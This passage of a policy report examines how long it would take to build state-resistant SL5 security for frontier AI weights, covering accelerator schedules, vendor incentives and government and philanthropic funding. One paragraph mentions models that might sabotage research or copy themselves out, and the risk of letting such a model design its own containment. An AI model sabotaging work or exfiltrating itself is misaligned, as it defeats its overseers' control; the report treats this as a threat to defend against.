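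Attackers can use AI too, so a new product may not stay secure for as long as SGX did. A funder could test the claimed time savings by paying a vendor to build one security block with AI tools and publish the date of every stage, from specification to working driver. Comparing those dates with the ones for the vendor's previous generation would show which stages became shorter.

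## Working out when the programme must start

The latest start date is the date when the protection has to work minus the time it takes to build. Forecasts of when the protection will be needed differ by more than 20 years. Published figures for the build time range only from two to five years, but they measure different things.

### What the published durations measure

In 2024, RAND wrote that developing and deploying the critical measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". It gave five years only as an example, and the passage includes no schedule to support it. Press coverage made the figure sound firmer. For example, SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* reported that the measures "could take five years to implement". Five years from the report's publication would end in mid-2029, but RAND doubted that the work would happen unless somebody actively asked for it. Five years from October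 2026 would end in October 2031.

The SL5 Task Force has published a target rather than an estimate. In May 2025, Thiergart said the aim was to let US laboratories deploy SL5 within three years, "ideally shorter", which meant May 2028 at the latest. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues were giving the target as 2028 or 2029. This is when laboratories should be able to choose SL5, and putting it into effect would take up to six months more. A laboratory that first had that choice at the end of 2029 might not be protected until mid-2030.

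The shortest figure is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author. Nevo calls for the US government to coordinate a national effort over two to three years. That effort could succeed without producing anything a laboratory can buy, because Nevo's goal for the hardware research is at least technology readiness level 5, and vendors would still have to build a product after that.

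### Dates of need

The task force argues for SL5 mainly in the case of a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement that it expects automated researchers by 2028, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the target as March 2028. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. Both companies benefit when investors believe such dates, but a company's own target is still a sensible date for planning its security, because it will need the protection by then if it meets the target.

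The trend in how long a task AI can complete points to a similar date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Seven doublings from 16 hours make 2,048 hours, about a working year. Counting from March 2026, AI would reach that in the second half of 2028. This is a rough extrapolation, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and a laboratory's work involves more than completing separate tasks.

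The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction.

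Much of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate AI research long before it met that test, so the panel's dates are probably too late for planning SL5, even if the forecasts are right. The schedule below uses three dates: 2028, which fits OpenAI's target and the task trend; 2030, which allows for two years of slippage; and 2035, for a planner who gives some weight to the panel.

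### The schedule in series and in parallel

The table lists the steps needed to put accelerators that resist state attacks into a working SL5 cluster. Several durations are assumptions. For example, *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, gives lead times for power and cooling only as "years". "Tape-out" is when a finished chip design goes to the factory.

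| Step | Shorter case | Longer case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing tamper resistance | 18 months | 48 months | Firms' estimates in Gekker and colleagues |
| Chip architecture and design, up to tape-out | 24 months | 36 months | Assumption |
| Tape-out to volume production | 12 months | 18 months | Assumption; each pass through the factory takes at least three months |
| Certifying the encryption module | 13 months | 18 months | FIPS 140-3 cases worked out earlier |
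| Building, with power and cooling | 24 months | 48 months | Assumption |
| Procurement and installation | 6 months | 12 months | Assumption |
| Attack tests on the finished cluster | 6 months | 12 months | Assumption |
| Activation | 6 months | 6 months | Task force's goal |

These steps take 109 months in the shorter case and 198 in the longer if they are done one after another. A sensible manager wouldn't plan it that way, but the steps could end up in sequence if vendors waited for orders and developers waited for finished chips before ordering a building.

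If the work runs in parallel, the total time depends on the chip. Design, production, installation, attack tests and activation must happen in sequence, which takes 54 or 84 months in total. Meanwhile, engineers can develop the tamper-resistant enclosure, certify early samples and construct the building. The dates below assume that the protection must work by 1 January of the year it is needed.

| Schedule | Total | Latest start for 2028 | Latest start for 2030 | Latest start for 2035 | Finish if work starts in October 2026 |
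|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, shorter | 4.5 years | July 2023 (passed) | July 2025 (passed) | July 2030 | April 2031 |
| Parallel, longer | 7 years | January 2021 (passed) | January 2023 (passed) | January 2028 | October 2033 |
| Series, shorter | 9.1 years | December 2018 (passed) | December 2020 (passed) | December 2025 (passed) | November 2035 |
| Series, longer | 16.5 years | July 2011 (passed) | July 2013 (passed) | July 2018 (passed) | April 2043 |

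The latest start dates for finishing by 2028 or 2030 have passed under every schedule. Only the parallel schedules can still meet 2035, and the longer one requires work to begin within 15 months. A planner who accepted the panel's date of 2050 could wait until 2043 to start on the same schedule.

The programme is still worth starting even if it will finish after the protection is needed, because each month's delay in starting adds a month of exposure. If the need arises in January 2028 and the protection works from April 2031, the laboratory is exposed for 39 months.

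A chip could still meet the task force's target if it already has the right features and is nearly ready for the factory. If a vendor taped out such a chip in January 2027, the remaining steps would take 30 months in the shorter case and end in July 2029. Anyone hoping to meet the target should therefore find out now whether the designs that vendors are about to finish have those features.

The history of similar hardware gives a rough check on the shorter case. Dhar and colleagues published Ascend-CC, their design for an accelerator that doesn't trust its host, in July 2024. If a product took 5.5 years to follow, as it did for GPU confidential computing, it would go on sale around the start of 2030. Installation, attack tests and activation would take until about mid-2031, close to the April 2031 date in the table. If the product took the median 12 years instead, the cluster would not be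 ready until early 2038.

Construction could run 12 months late in the shorter parallel case and 6 months late in the longer one without delaying the programme, so paying builders to work faster would not make it finish sooner. Pilot projects could use up that slack. Nevo recommends building small pilots, used only to run trained models, before full-scale facilities. If a two-year pilot had to finish before construction began, the shorter schedule would grow from 4.5 to 5.5 years and the longer one from 7 to 8.5. A developer could avoid much of this delay by securing the site and its power supply during the pilot.

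A chip designed now may be out of date when it is ready, because Nvidia could release four new generations during a 54-month programme. The same problem contributed to the cancellation of Digital's VAX security kernel. But roots of trust, encryption engines, specifications and test methods can carry over between generations. A vendor that develops them as separate blocks can put them into whichever chip comes next, and missing one release means a delay of about a year. Choices tied to a particular product, such as how the enclosure removes heat, should wait as long as possible.

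Planners who wait for AI to speed up the design work will finish sooner only if AI saves more time than they spend waiting. Design takes 24 of the 54 months in the shorter schedule. If AI halved that time, a programme that waited more than a year would finish later than one that started now and never used AI. Even if AI made the design instantaneous, the wait would have to be under two years. A programme that starts now can also adopt better tools as they appear.

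AI that could design a secure accelerator largely by itself could probably also do much of a laboratory's AI research, so the laboratory would need the accelerator at about the same time as AI became able to design it. Manufacturing, installation, testing and activation would still take another 30 months. Thiergart and colleagues also want SL5 to protect against models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, and it would be dangerous to let such a model design the hardware meant to contain it.

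### Building the means before paying to use them

Because the dates are uncertain, the task force and Nevo both aim for what they call optionality. Developers and governments would start now on the parts of SL5 that take a long time to prepare, but a laboratory would turn on the burdensome restrictions only when it had a model that needed them. If it never had such a model, it would have paid for the preparation but avoided years of slower work. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress.

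Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on computing. Encryption that slows training by 13 percent, as in the tests on eight B200s, would waste $1.3 billion a year. Petrie and Aarne aimed for built-in protection that would add 1 or 2 percent to costs, which here is $100 million to $200 million a year. If the laboratory bought protected hardware three years early but left the encryption off, it would pay $300 million to $600 million and avoid $3.9 billion in lost computing. The saving could be smaller, because 1 or 2 percent is only a goal and nobody has built the hardware.

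| Part of SL5 | What must exist beforehand | What can wait for activation |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Security features in the silicon | Turning on encryption and strict code checks |
| Building | Shielding, hardened walls, interlocking doors | Restricting entry to the most highly vetted staff |
| Network | Outbound limiters, isolated cabling | Disconnecting outside links |
| Staff | Enough vetted people | Requiring two people for sensitive operations |

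Some preparations expire. Thiergart and colleagues want staff with the highest level of access screened again every 13 months, so a laboratory that vetted them in 2027 and activated SL5 in 2029 would have to rescreen them in between. Engineers also need practice with the equipment. They could run one cluster under full SL5 rules for two weeks each year to find out whether six months is a realistic activation time.

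Activation can also come too late. At the AI Futures Project's doubling time, the length of tasks AI can handle grows 2.5 to 2.8 times in six months. A laboratory that waited until a model could automate its research would leave that model exposed for half a year while it improved further. The trigger should therefore be a capability the laboratory expects to reach at least six months before it can automate its research, even though some activations will prove unnecessary.

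Keeping the option of SL5 open suits a funder who isn't sure it is needed, because the most expensive decisions come last. But leaving those decisions until last also makes it easier never to make them. A laboratory in a close race may keep postponing activation, because the cost is immediate and the theft might not happen. A government or board that pays for the preparation could ask the laboratory to agree in advance on what would trigger activation.

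### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

If openly released models are only a few months behind the best private ones, a state could wait for them instead of stealing a private model. It could also use distillation, which means training its own model on a private model's answers. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, a determined state can always build last year's model. The paper puts the cost of current frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

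At that rate, repeating a $2 billion training run would cost about $700 million after one year and $250 million after two, assuming that computing accounts for the whole cost and the state has the improved algorithms. Cheaper hardware would reduce the cost further. Within two years, therefore, a stolen copy loses most of its value as a way to save money.

The best private model can still be worth stealing for the time it saves. If open models are six months behind, and the length of task AI can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, open models can handle tasks only 35 to 40 percent as long as the best private model can. A thief could close that gap immediately and perhaps get ahead by using the stolen model for AI research. Developers may also stop releasing open models once those models can do such research.

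Distillation requires a large number of the target model's answers. It is therefore a serious threat to a model with millions of customers, but much less of a threat to one that a laboratory uses only for its own research, because outsiders would first have to steal the answers. The task force's main case is a model used only for internal research.

The objection is strongest for models already on sale. RAND says the choice of security level should depend partly on whether comparable capabilities are available elsewhere, and that there is no value in securing copies of a model once it is public. A developer could therefore reserve SL5 for its newest internal models and move each one to ordinary protection when open models catch up. It would need far fewer protected accelerators than it would to cover every model it sells, but developing the first protected accelerator would take just as long.

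### Using guards and isolation until the chips arrive

Guards, walls and disconnected networks might protect a model without new chips, as in RAND's sealed data center. But even in the shorter case, a new building begun in October 2026 would not be ready until October 2028, seven months after OpenAI's target. A laboratory that needed protection sooner would have to convert an existing building. Pilot facilities could also help, since Nevo suggests using them in an emergency to house models that are found to need protection only after they have been trained.

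Gekker and colleagues argue that SL5 needs secure locations, physical isolation and counterintelligence support against foreign infiltration that only a government can supply. Negotiating agreements on these could take months or years, so the substitute for new chips also has a lead time.

Training and research are harder to protect this way because many people need access to the systems that hold the weights. Some of RAND's 2024 interviewees insisted that weights could not be secure unless authorized access was cut to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, a laboratory could protect its weights well if only a small research team had access to them, but not while working as it normally does.

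Laboratories can do some useful work before 2028. RAND judged most of its urgent recommendations achievable within about a year, including keeping weights on fewer systems and setting up programmes against insider threats. A laboratory that began in October 2026 could finish these measures about five months before OpenAI's target date, but they would not bring the laboratory to SL5. RAND advises organizations that need several security levels within a few years to start the slow measures in parallel.

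If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target, its automated researcher could be running for about three years before a cluster designed for SL5 is ready. During that time, a laboratory in that position could confine its most valuable models to an isolated building and limit access to a few dozen people, or it could keep working normally and accept that a state might steal them.

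## Whether customers will pay chip vendors to build it

Designing and producing a new accelerator takes up most of the shortest schedule for reaching SL5, and only chip vendors can do it. If enough customers paid for protection against states, vendors would build it without public money. Customers already pay for confidential computing, but most of them want protection from attackers weaker than states.

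### The demand so far

Nvidia lets customers use confidential computing free for research and trials but requires a paid licence for production, according to its *Reference Implementations*. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Apple among the customers and reports that Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use the technology to protect model weights on other companies' premises.

On-premises sales are the best commercial reason for vendors to go further. Many companies want to run a frontier model in their own building to keep their data there and avoid paying for each request. Nvidia reports that Google offers its Gemini models this way. The developer then has to send its weights to a building it doesn't control. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists unencrypted weights and model keys among the things such a customer should not be trusted with. The customer may have the server for years,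 so a developer has reason to ask for physical protection even if it isn't concerned about state attackers.

Nvidia has also improved security over several chip generations. Nertney describes how the V100 began checking its firmware, the T4 encrypted it, the Ampere generation added a separate chip to check it again, and the H100 introduced confidential computing. Nvidia made all of these changes before RAND defined SL5. An optimist could expect memory encryption and tamper response to follow in the same way.

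A few buyers already take physical attacks seriously. In a 2024 post, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple described photographing the components of its AI servers at high resolution, then sealing each server and activating a tamper switch. But those servers used Apple's own chips, so Apple didn't have to persuade a vendor.

### Televisions, bank cards and game consoles

Pay-television companies, banks and console makers all paid for tamper-resistant chips that ended up in other people's homes. The television companies kept their keys in smart cards, which pirates repeatedly broke. In January 2001, the US satellite company DirecTV sent a signal that disabled an estimated 100,000 pirate cards.

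Banks adopted chip cards faster when fraud cost them money. In October 2015, US card networks began charging losses from counterfeit cards to the bank or shop that had not adopted chips. Visa later reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen 76 percent at shops that had adopted them.

These companies could measure their losses, and the chips only had to make theft unprofitable. A player who pirates 20 games at $60 each saves $1,200, so a console is secure enough if breaking into it costs more than that. A state that steals a model could avoid a $2 billion training run, which would justify spending more than a million times as much to break into one chip. DirecTV could also send out new cards after a break, but a developer can't recall stolen weights.

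The precedents show that vendors will build tamper resistance for a buyer who loses money without it, but they are weak evidence that it would stop a state.

### Attacks that buyers and vendors accept

Most buyers of confidential computing worry about a curious employee at the cloud provider or an attacker who has taken over the host. *Security Model*, from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, covers both threats, along with insiders at Cohere itself, but lists side channels and attacks that need deep physical access as remaining risks. Cohere, which is buying protection for its own service, has therefore accepted much the same limits as the chip vendors set.

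Vendors held to those limits even after the memory-bus attacks of 2025, which Intel (2025) and AMD both kept out of scope. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that Intel issued no CVE, the public number that identifies a security flaw. Many companies use CVEs to decide what to repair, so they may never list this problem for repair.

Nvidia's sales page for its Rubin generation doesn't mention physical attacks. No rival promises more protection against them, so no large vendor is losing customers for that reason.

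The cheapest attacks may still create a market for defenses. They use equipment that costs under $1,000, which criminals and dishonest customers can afford, so ordinary buyers have a reason to complain. A vendor could address those complaints in its next design without trying to stop an agency that can open the chip package.

### Developers bear only part of the harm

Theft or sabotage may harm the developer much less than it harms everyone else. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a war. The backdoor would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime.

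Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and other people $9.5 billion, and better hardware would reduce the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. The hardware is then worth $100 million to the developer and $2 billion to everyone combined. If it costs $500 million, buying it would benefit the country overall, but the developer would lose $400 million. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever most of the harm falls on others.

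Security also slows training. At the 13 percent overhead measured on eight B200s, a 90-day run would take almost 12 days longer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have less reason to invest in security if they believe their rivals aren't doing so.

They also give the opposing argument, that developers already have commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property and the money and expertise to do it. This is persuasive for theft by criminals or business rivals, but weaker for theft by a state, because the developer may never discover the theft and so never count the loss.

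### What developers have promised

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026. It requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though Anthropic says the goals "are not hard commitments". The policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

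Anthropic (2026) updated the roadmap on 19 October. Its engineers had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security rules, mostly to find out how much an isolated network would reduce productivity. They had not focused on equally strict physical security. In May, the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

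Anthropic also added the physical security of data centers to a list of improvements, most of which it aims to make by July 2027. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before that deadline. The October goals include no date for SL5 or new chips, although the public version omits some details.

Nevo was more critical of the frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in 2025. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI named no concrete security benchmark. Either company may have gone further since.

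Anthropic's prototypes are useful because they show engineers which equipment is missing. But a vendor needs an order before it changes a chip, and it cannot reliably forecast sales from a goal that the customer can revise.

### One percent of $725 billion

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, by Tom's Hardware. If security added 1 percent to that spending, it would cost about $7 billion. The actual cost should be lower, because much of the money pays for buildings, power and computers that will never hold frontier weights.

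The protection's cost per accelerator depends mostly on how many buyers share the engineering cost. The table assumes that the protection takes $1 billion of extra engineering and that an accelerator costs $35,000. It leaves out the cost of making the extra parts.

| Accelerators sharing the cost | Added cost for each | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000, enough for one SL5 cluster | $10,000 | 29% |
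| 1 million | $1,000 | 2.9% |
| 5 million | $200 | 0.6% |

A vendor would therefore want to put the protection in every chip it sells. That is realistic for encryption engines, which take up little of the chip and which customers can leave switched off. It is much harder for a sealed enclosure, which would complicate cooling and repairs for every customer.

If all $725 billion of equipment ran 3 percent slower, the lost capacity would be worth about $22 billion, but only a small part of the equipment would need full protection.

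The four companies could afford $7 billion, but none of them would get most of the benefit, and some of the laboratories that need SL5 are their customers.

### Who can change a chip's design

Nvidia could do the most by itself, because so many developers use its accelerators. But a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $35,000 each costs $3.5 billion, about 0.5 percent of the four companies' planned spending. One SL5 order of that size is unlikely to change Nvidia's schedule. For much of the time since 2023, buyers have also had to compete for Nvidia's chips, so they have been in a weak position to demand new features.

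Google is in a better position to act alone. It designs its own accelerators, develops frontier models on them and rents them to other companies, so it would keep more of the benefit. Anthropic, which agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of these chips, could provide some of the demand that might lead Google to add confidential computing to them. An extra $1,000 on each of a million chips would cover the $1 billion of engineering in the table.

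OpenAI announced in the same month that it would design accelerators with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI can ask for security features before the design is finished, without having to convince thousands of other customers. Custom chips may start further behind, though, because Nvidia has already developed confidential computing over three generations of chips.

Rival companies have already cooperated on a small part of a chip, the Caliptra root of trust. Agreeing to buy whole accelerators together would be harder and could raise questions under competition law. It would be simpler for them to publish one specification and separately order chips that meet it.

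The most promising route to better protection is probably a large order from a developer to a company that designs its own accelerators. If that company then sold the protection to others, Nvidia would have a competitor to match.

### Turning a need into an order

In an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets agreed conditions. In 2022, Alphabet, Meta and three other companies made such a commitment for $925 million of carbon removal. Accelerator buyers could jointly promise to pay 3 percent extra for a million chips, a premium of about $1.05 billion, if independent testers failed to extract keys or weights from them.

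That would protect the vendor from the weak sales that ended Digital's VAX security kernel. The vendor would still lose its investment if the chip failed the test, so it might ask for part of the money earlier. Buyers would also have to accept that a state could still break into a chip that passed.

Work on a shared specification costs far less and can begin immediately, but it doesn't pay vendors. Voluntary rules have had mixed results. Mitch and colleagues describe how the payment-card industry wrote and enforced its own security standard, although some approved scanning tools missed known flaws. US electricity companies had voluntary rules for years, but some didn't fully follow them, and Congress made enforcement possible in 2005.

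Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause by losing a model. It worked for bank cards because fraud appears on someone's statement, but the theft of weights can go unnoticed or unreported. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not inform the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. Damages from serious misuse could also exceed everything the developer owns.

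Liability therefore depends on better reporting. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, treats theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a definition that would cover the theft itself. Insurers could also add some pressure. IAPS argues that a standard for AI data centers would let companies show insurers how secure they are.

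A legal requirement could force every frontier developer to pay at the same time, which would remove the advantage of skipping security. Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance, but also as the most burdensome for industry. A milder option, making security a condition of federal contracts, would affect only developers that want to sell to the government. The ratings are largely judgement, because there is little public data on which past schemes produced the best security.

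SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far too little to justify a new chip. Lawmakers can't usefully require a chip that nobody sells, so they would have to set a deadline several years ahead. Vendors might doubt that such a law would last that long, given that the legal authority for federal security rules at chemical plants expired in 2023.

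Buyers could start with a specification, then sign purchase commitments that refer to it. Waiting for a law first would delay both, since legislation is the slowest step. A law could require the hardware once at least one vendor has passed the tests.

### What the market will probably supply

The forecasts below are judgements that assume no new purchase commitments, laws or public funding.

| Missing part | Will the market supply it? | Reason |
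|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links and attestation for a whole rack | Yes, and Nvidia already advertises them | Cloud customers and AI developers want them |
| Accelerator that doesn't rely on its host | Probably in part | It would help developers that place models in customers' buildings |
| Encryption of high-bandwidth memory | Probably | It needs little of the chip and can be sold to everyone |
| Integrity codes and freshness counters for that memory | Uncertain | They take up memory and can slow the chip |
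| Server memory that resists cheap interposers | Probably, in a later processor generation | Criminals can afford the attack |
| Enclosure that resists a state | Unlikely | It makes cooling and repairs harder, and few buyers need it |
| Evidence that a chip has no hidden functions | Unlikely | Vendors would have to reveal their designs |
| CHERI server processor | Unlikely by 2029 | No vendor has announced one |
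| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Only if a laboratory orders it | The device is simple, but it has few other buyers |
| Secure weight module | A weaker version at most | On-site sales might pay for protection against customers, but not against states |

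## Government and philanthropic programmes that could fund the work

The market is least likely to supply things such as an enclosure that resists state attackers, evidence that a chip has no hidden functions, and a CHERI server processor. Governments and charitable foundations have funded research on similar problems, usually with far less money than an advanced chip costs to develop.

### Nevo's plan for dividing the work

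Nevo wants the White House's National Security Council and science office to run the two-to-three-year effort, because it involves so many agencies. Under Nevo's plan, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would take new hardware to technology readiness level 5 or higher. That research would cover confidential computing, defences against timing attacks and components that resist physical attack. DARPA would also expand TRACTOR, its programme for translating C code into Rust automatically, and start a formal verification programme for frontier AI.

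Other agencies would do work that research grants can't cover. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware and software come from. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter as a foreign state would, using unpublished software flaws, break-ins and deception.

Work on the data centers would have three stages. Agencies would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether they could convert an existing site. The Defense or Energy Department would then build small pilot sites, used only to run trained models, where it could test equipment, teach staff and host government work. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

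Nevo doesn't estimate the cost of the hardware research, but it should be much less than the cost of the buildings. If designing protection into an accelerator takes $1 billion of engineering, as assumed earlier, that is 5 percent of a $20 billion construction programme. Nevo also considers each action worth taking on its own, so the research doesn't have to wait for Congress to approve the buildings.

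### DARPA's isolation hardware and secure processors

In January 2019, DARPA announced GAPS, a programme to develop hardware that physically separates sensitive data from risky connections. DARPA expected to spend $54.4 million on it, according to FedScoop's *DARPA wants to move beyond the air gap*. Nextgov's *The Pentagon Is Exploring New Ways to Isolate Its Networks* (2019) reported awards of $12.7 million to Northrop Grumman and $7.3 million to Galois. GE received $8.6 million and Perspecta Labs $6.6 million, bringing the total for the four awards to $35.2 million.

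GE's device used reconfigurable chips to control data passing between networks of different sensitivity, and the company hoped that power utilities would adopt it. A weight enclave needs something similar at its boundary. DARPA's web page for the programme, *Guaranteed Architecture for Physical Security* (GAPS), lists it as complete but names no product. A laboratory that wants an outbound limiter should ask the contractors what they still have before paying for new development.

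A new DARPA programme on the same timetable as GAPS would be too slow for the shortest SL5 schedule. Perspecta's GAPS contract covered three phases over 54 months, according to HSToday's *Perspecta Labs Receives $6.6 Million Award*. If DARPA announced a programme in October 2026 and signed its first contract four months later, as it did for GAPS, 54 months of work would end in August 2031. Under the shortest schedule, a protected cluster must be running by April 2031, and its accelerator design goes to the factory in October 2028. If the three phases were equal in length, the first would end only two months before the design goes to the factory.

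DARPA's SSITH programme developed processors whose hardware blocks software attacks, and one of its teams used CHERI. Galois was one of nine companies and colleges involved, and its contract alone grew to $16.6 million, according to *DARPA extends contract with Galois for trusted computing hardware design tools* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

In 2020, DARPA offered outside researchers rewards for breaking the SSITH designs. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours trying, and only 10 attacks succeeded (DARPA, *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses*, 2021). The teams deployed and verified three fixes during the contest. DARPA later released the test platform and tools as open source (DARPA, 2021).

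Ten successful attacks in 13,000 hours is a good result against ordinary attackers, but a state operation with 1,000 people could put in that many hours in two working days. The researchers also had only virtual access to the processors, so the contest did not test resistance to physical attacks.

### Britain's investment in CHERI

Digital Security by Design, which ran from 2019 to 2025, is the largest of these programmes with a published budget. The British government put in £70 million at first and expected industry to add £117 million, according to the *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) from UKRI, the country's main public research funder. The government later added £13.5 million, and UKRI credits industry with £270 million. A UK government policy paper gives industry's share as £200 million, so £270 million is safer to treat as an upper estimate.

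The programme began with an unusually mature idea, CHERI, which had already received more than ten years and 150 researcher-years of work, according to University of Cambridge's *Digital security by design*. The Cambridge team wanted to change the whole computer industry, which it thought a start-up could not do. The programme funded Arm's Morello board, which UKRI (2025) describes as a demonstrator for testing whether CHERI's benefits justify deploying it.

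Britain has since moved its support towards products. In UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*, Microsoft welcomes the programme's funding of SCI Semiconductor, which is adopting a CHERI core that Microsoft released as open source. The government also plans to help companies whose CHERI chips have immediate commercial relevance, with up to £3 million according to the University of Cambridge. That is less than 4 percent of the public money spent on Digital Security by Design. It could help a microcontroller company, but developing a new server processor can cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

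### Verified software, chip imaging and other research

DARPA's HACMS programme, which began in 2012, applied formal verification to real vehicles. In 2015, its testers spent six weeks trying to take over an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4. They started with access to part of its computer but could not reach the flight controls. SL5 needs the same kind of test for a host or key server. TRACTOR, which DARPA announced in 2024, could help with the millions of lines of C in operating systems and drivers.

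IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has worked on two of the hardest problems. Its TrojAI programme looked for hidden behaviour that an attacker had trained into a model. Its RAVEN programme aimed to image every layer of one square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in under 25 days. At 25 days per square centimetre, one machine would need 200 days to image an 800-square-millimetre accelerator and about 55 years to image 100 of them.

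The NSF mostly funds universities. Its $10 million DeepSpec project, which began in 2016, worked on joining verified compilers, operating systems and processors. The British research agency ARIA has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. The programme's tools for writing specifications could also be useful for hardware proofs, although that is not its purpose.

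The Energy Department has guarded sites and some of the world's largest computers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That July, the department chose four of its sites for new AI data centers. One of those sites could host Nevo's pilot, but SL5 requires more than a guarded federal site.

### What followed the AI Action Plan

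In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The clearest result so far is NIST's draft SP 800-239, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects the final version to influence federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

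The defence authorization act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and apply that framework through contracts. Authorization acts set policy and spending limits, but Congress provides the money in separate appropriations acts. A vendor should not count on funding from a provision in the 2026 or 2027 act until an appropriation or a contract follows.

Britain's science ministry, AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre began a joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure in January 2026. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, lists theft of model weights among the threats to address. The trade association techUK (2026) reports that the programme will assess what Britain can already do, then develop and test new approaches with industry and universities.

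The AI Security Institute also runs a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects. One could measure how much encryption slows traffic between two eight-GPU servers. Renting the servers for a month would cost about $58,000, assuming $5 an hour per GPU.

### What philanthropy pays for

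Philanthropic money has mostly paid for plans, standards and early prototypes. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported the start of the SL5 Task Force, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The task force brought together more than 100 participants and finished its draft standard by the end of 2025. It also proposed clearance levels for laboratory staff and released a searchable catalogue of the Pentagon security controls that SL5 builds on.

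The work has since moved closer to engineering. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, describes Thiergart as chief executive of a "tech lab" that is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier laboratories. A mock data center can show whether researchers can work under the rules and whether the boundary devices function, but it can't test an accelerator that nobody has made.

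multipliercg, in *Securing AI from exfiltration*, names another group, Intelligence Security Lab, that is developing highly secure clusters. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, offers grants for provably secure architectures. But Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* warned applicants that it would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

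Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund started with more than $10 million in 2023, and the remaining money is for narrow projects on urgent safety and security problems.

A foundation can probably achieve the most by preparing work for a larger funder. The SL5 Task Force planned to write proposals for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA. A grant could pay engineers to specify an enclosure or an outbound limiter, build a rough version and design the test. An agency could then start by contracting for a serious prototype.

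Government should also pay for an independent review of the plans, because a few donors support much of the published work. Open Philanthropy helped fund both the task force and the report on governance by Mitch and colleagues at RAND. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's donors in 2025 included Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and Meta, though they did not necessarily fund its work on SL5.

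### Tamper protection that agencies keep secret

Armed forces have long had to protect secret electronics from enemies who capture a missile or take apart an exported aircraft. Some of their methods could presumably protect AI accelerators too, but Nevo notes that the US government has declined to share some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive.

Caution is reasonable because an attacker who knows which sensors guard a device, and what makes them erase its keys, can practise getting past them. If a weapon and a commercial accelerator used the same sensors, a foreign state could buy hundreds of the accelerators, practise on them, and use what it learned against the weapon.

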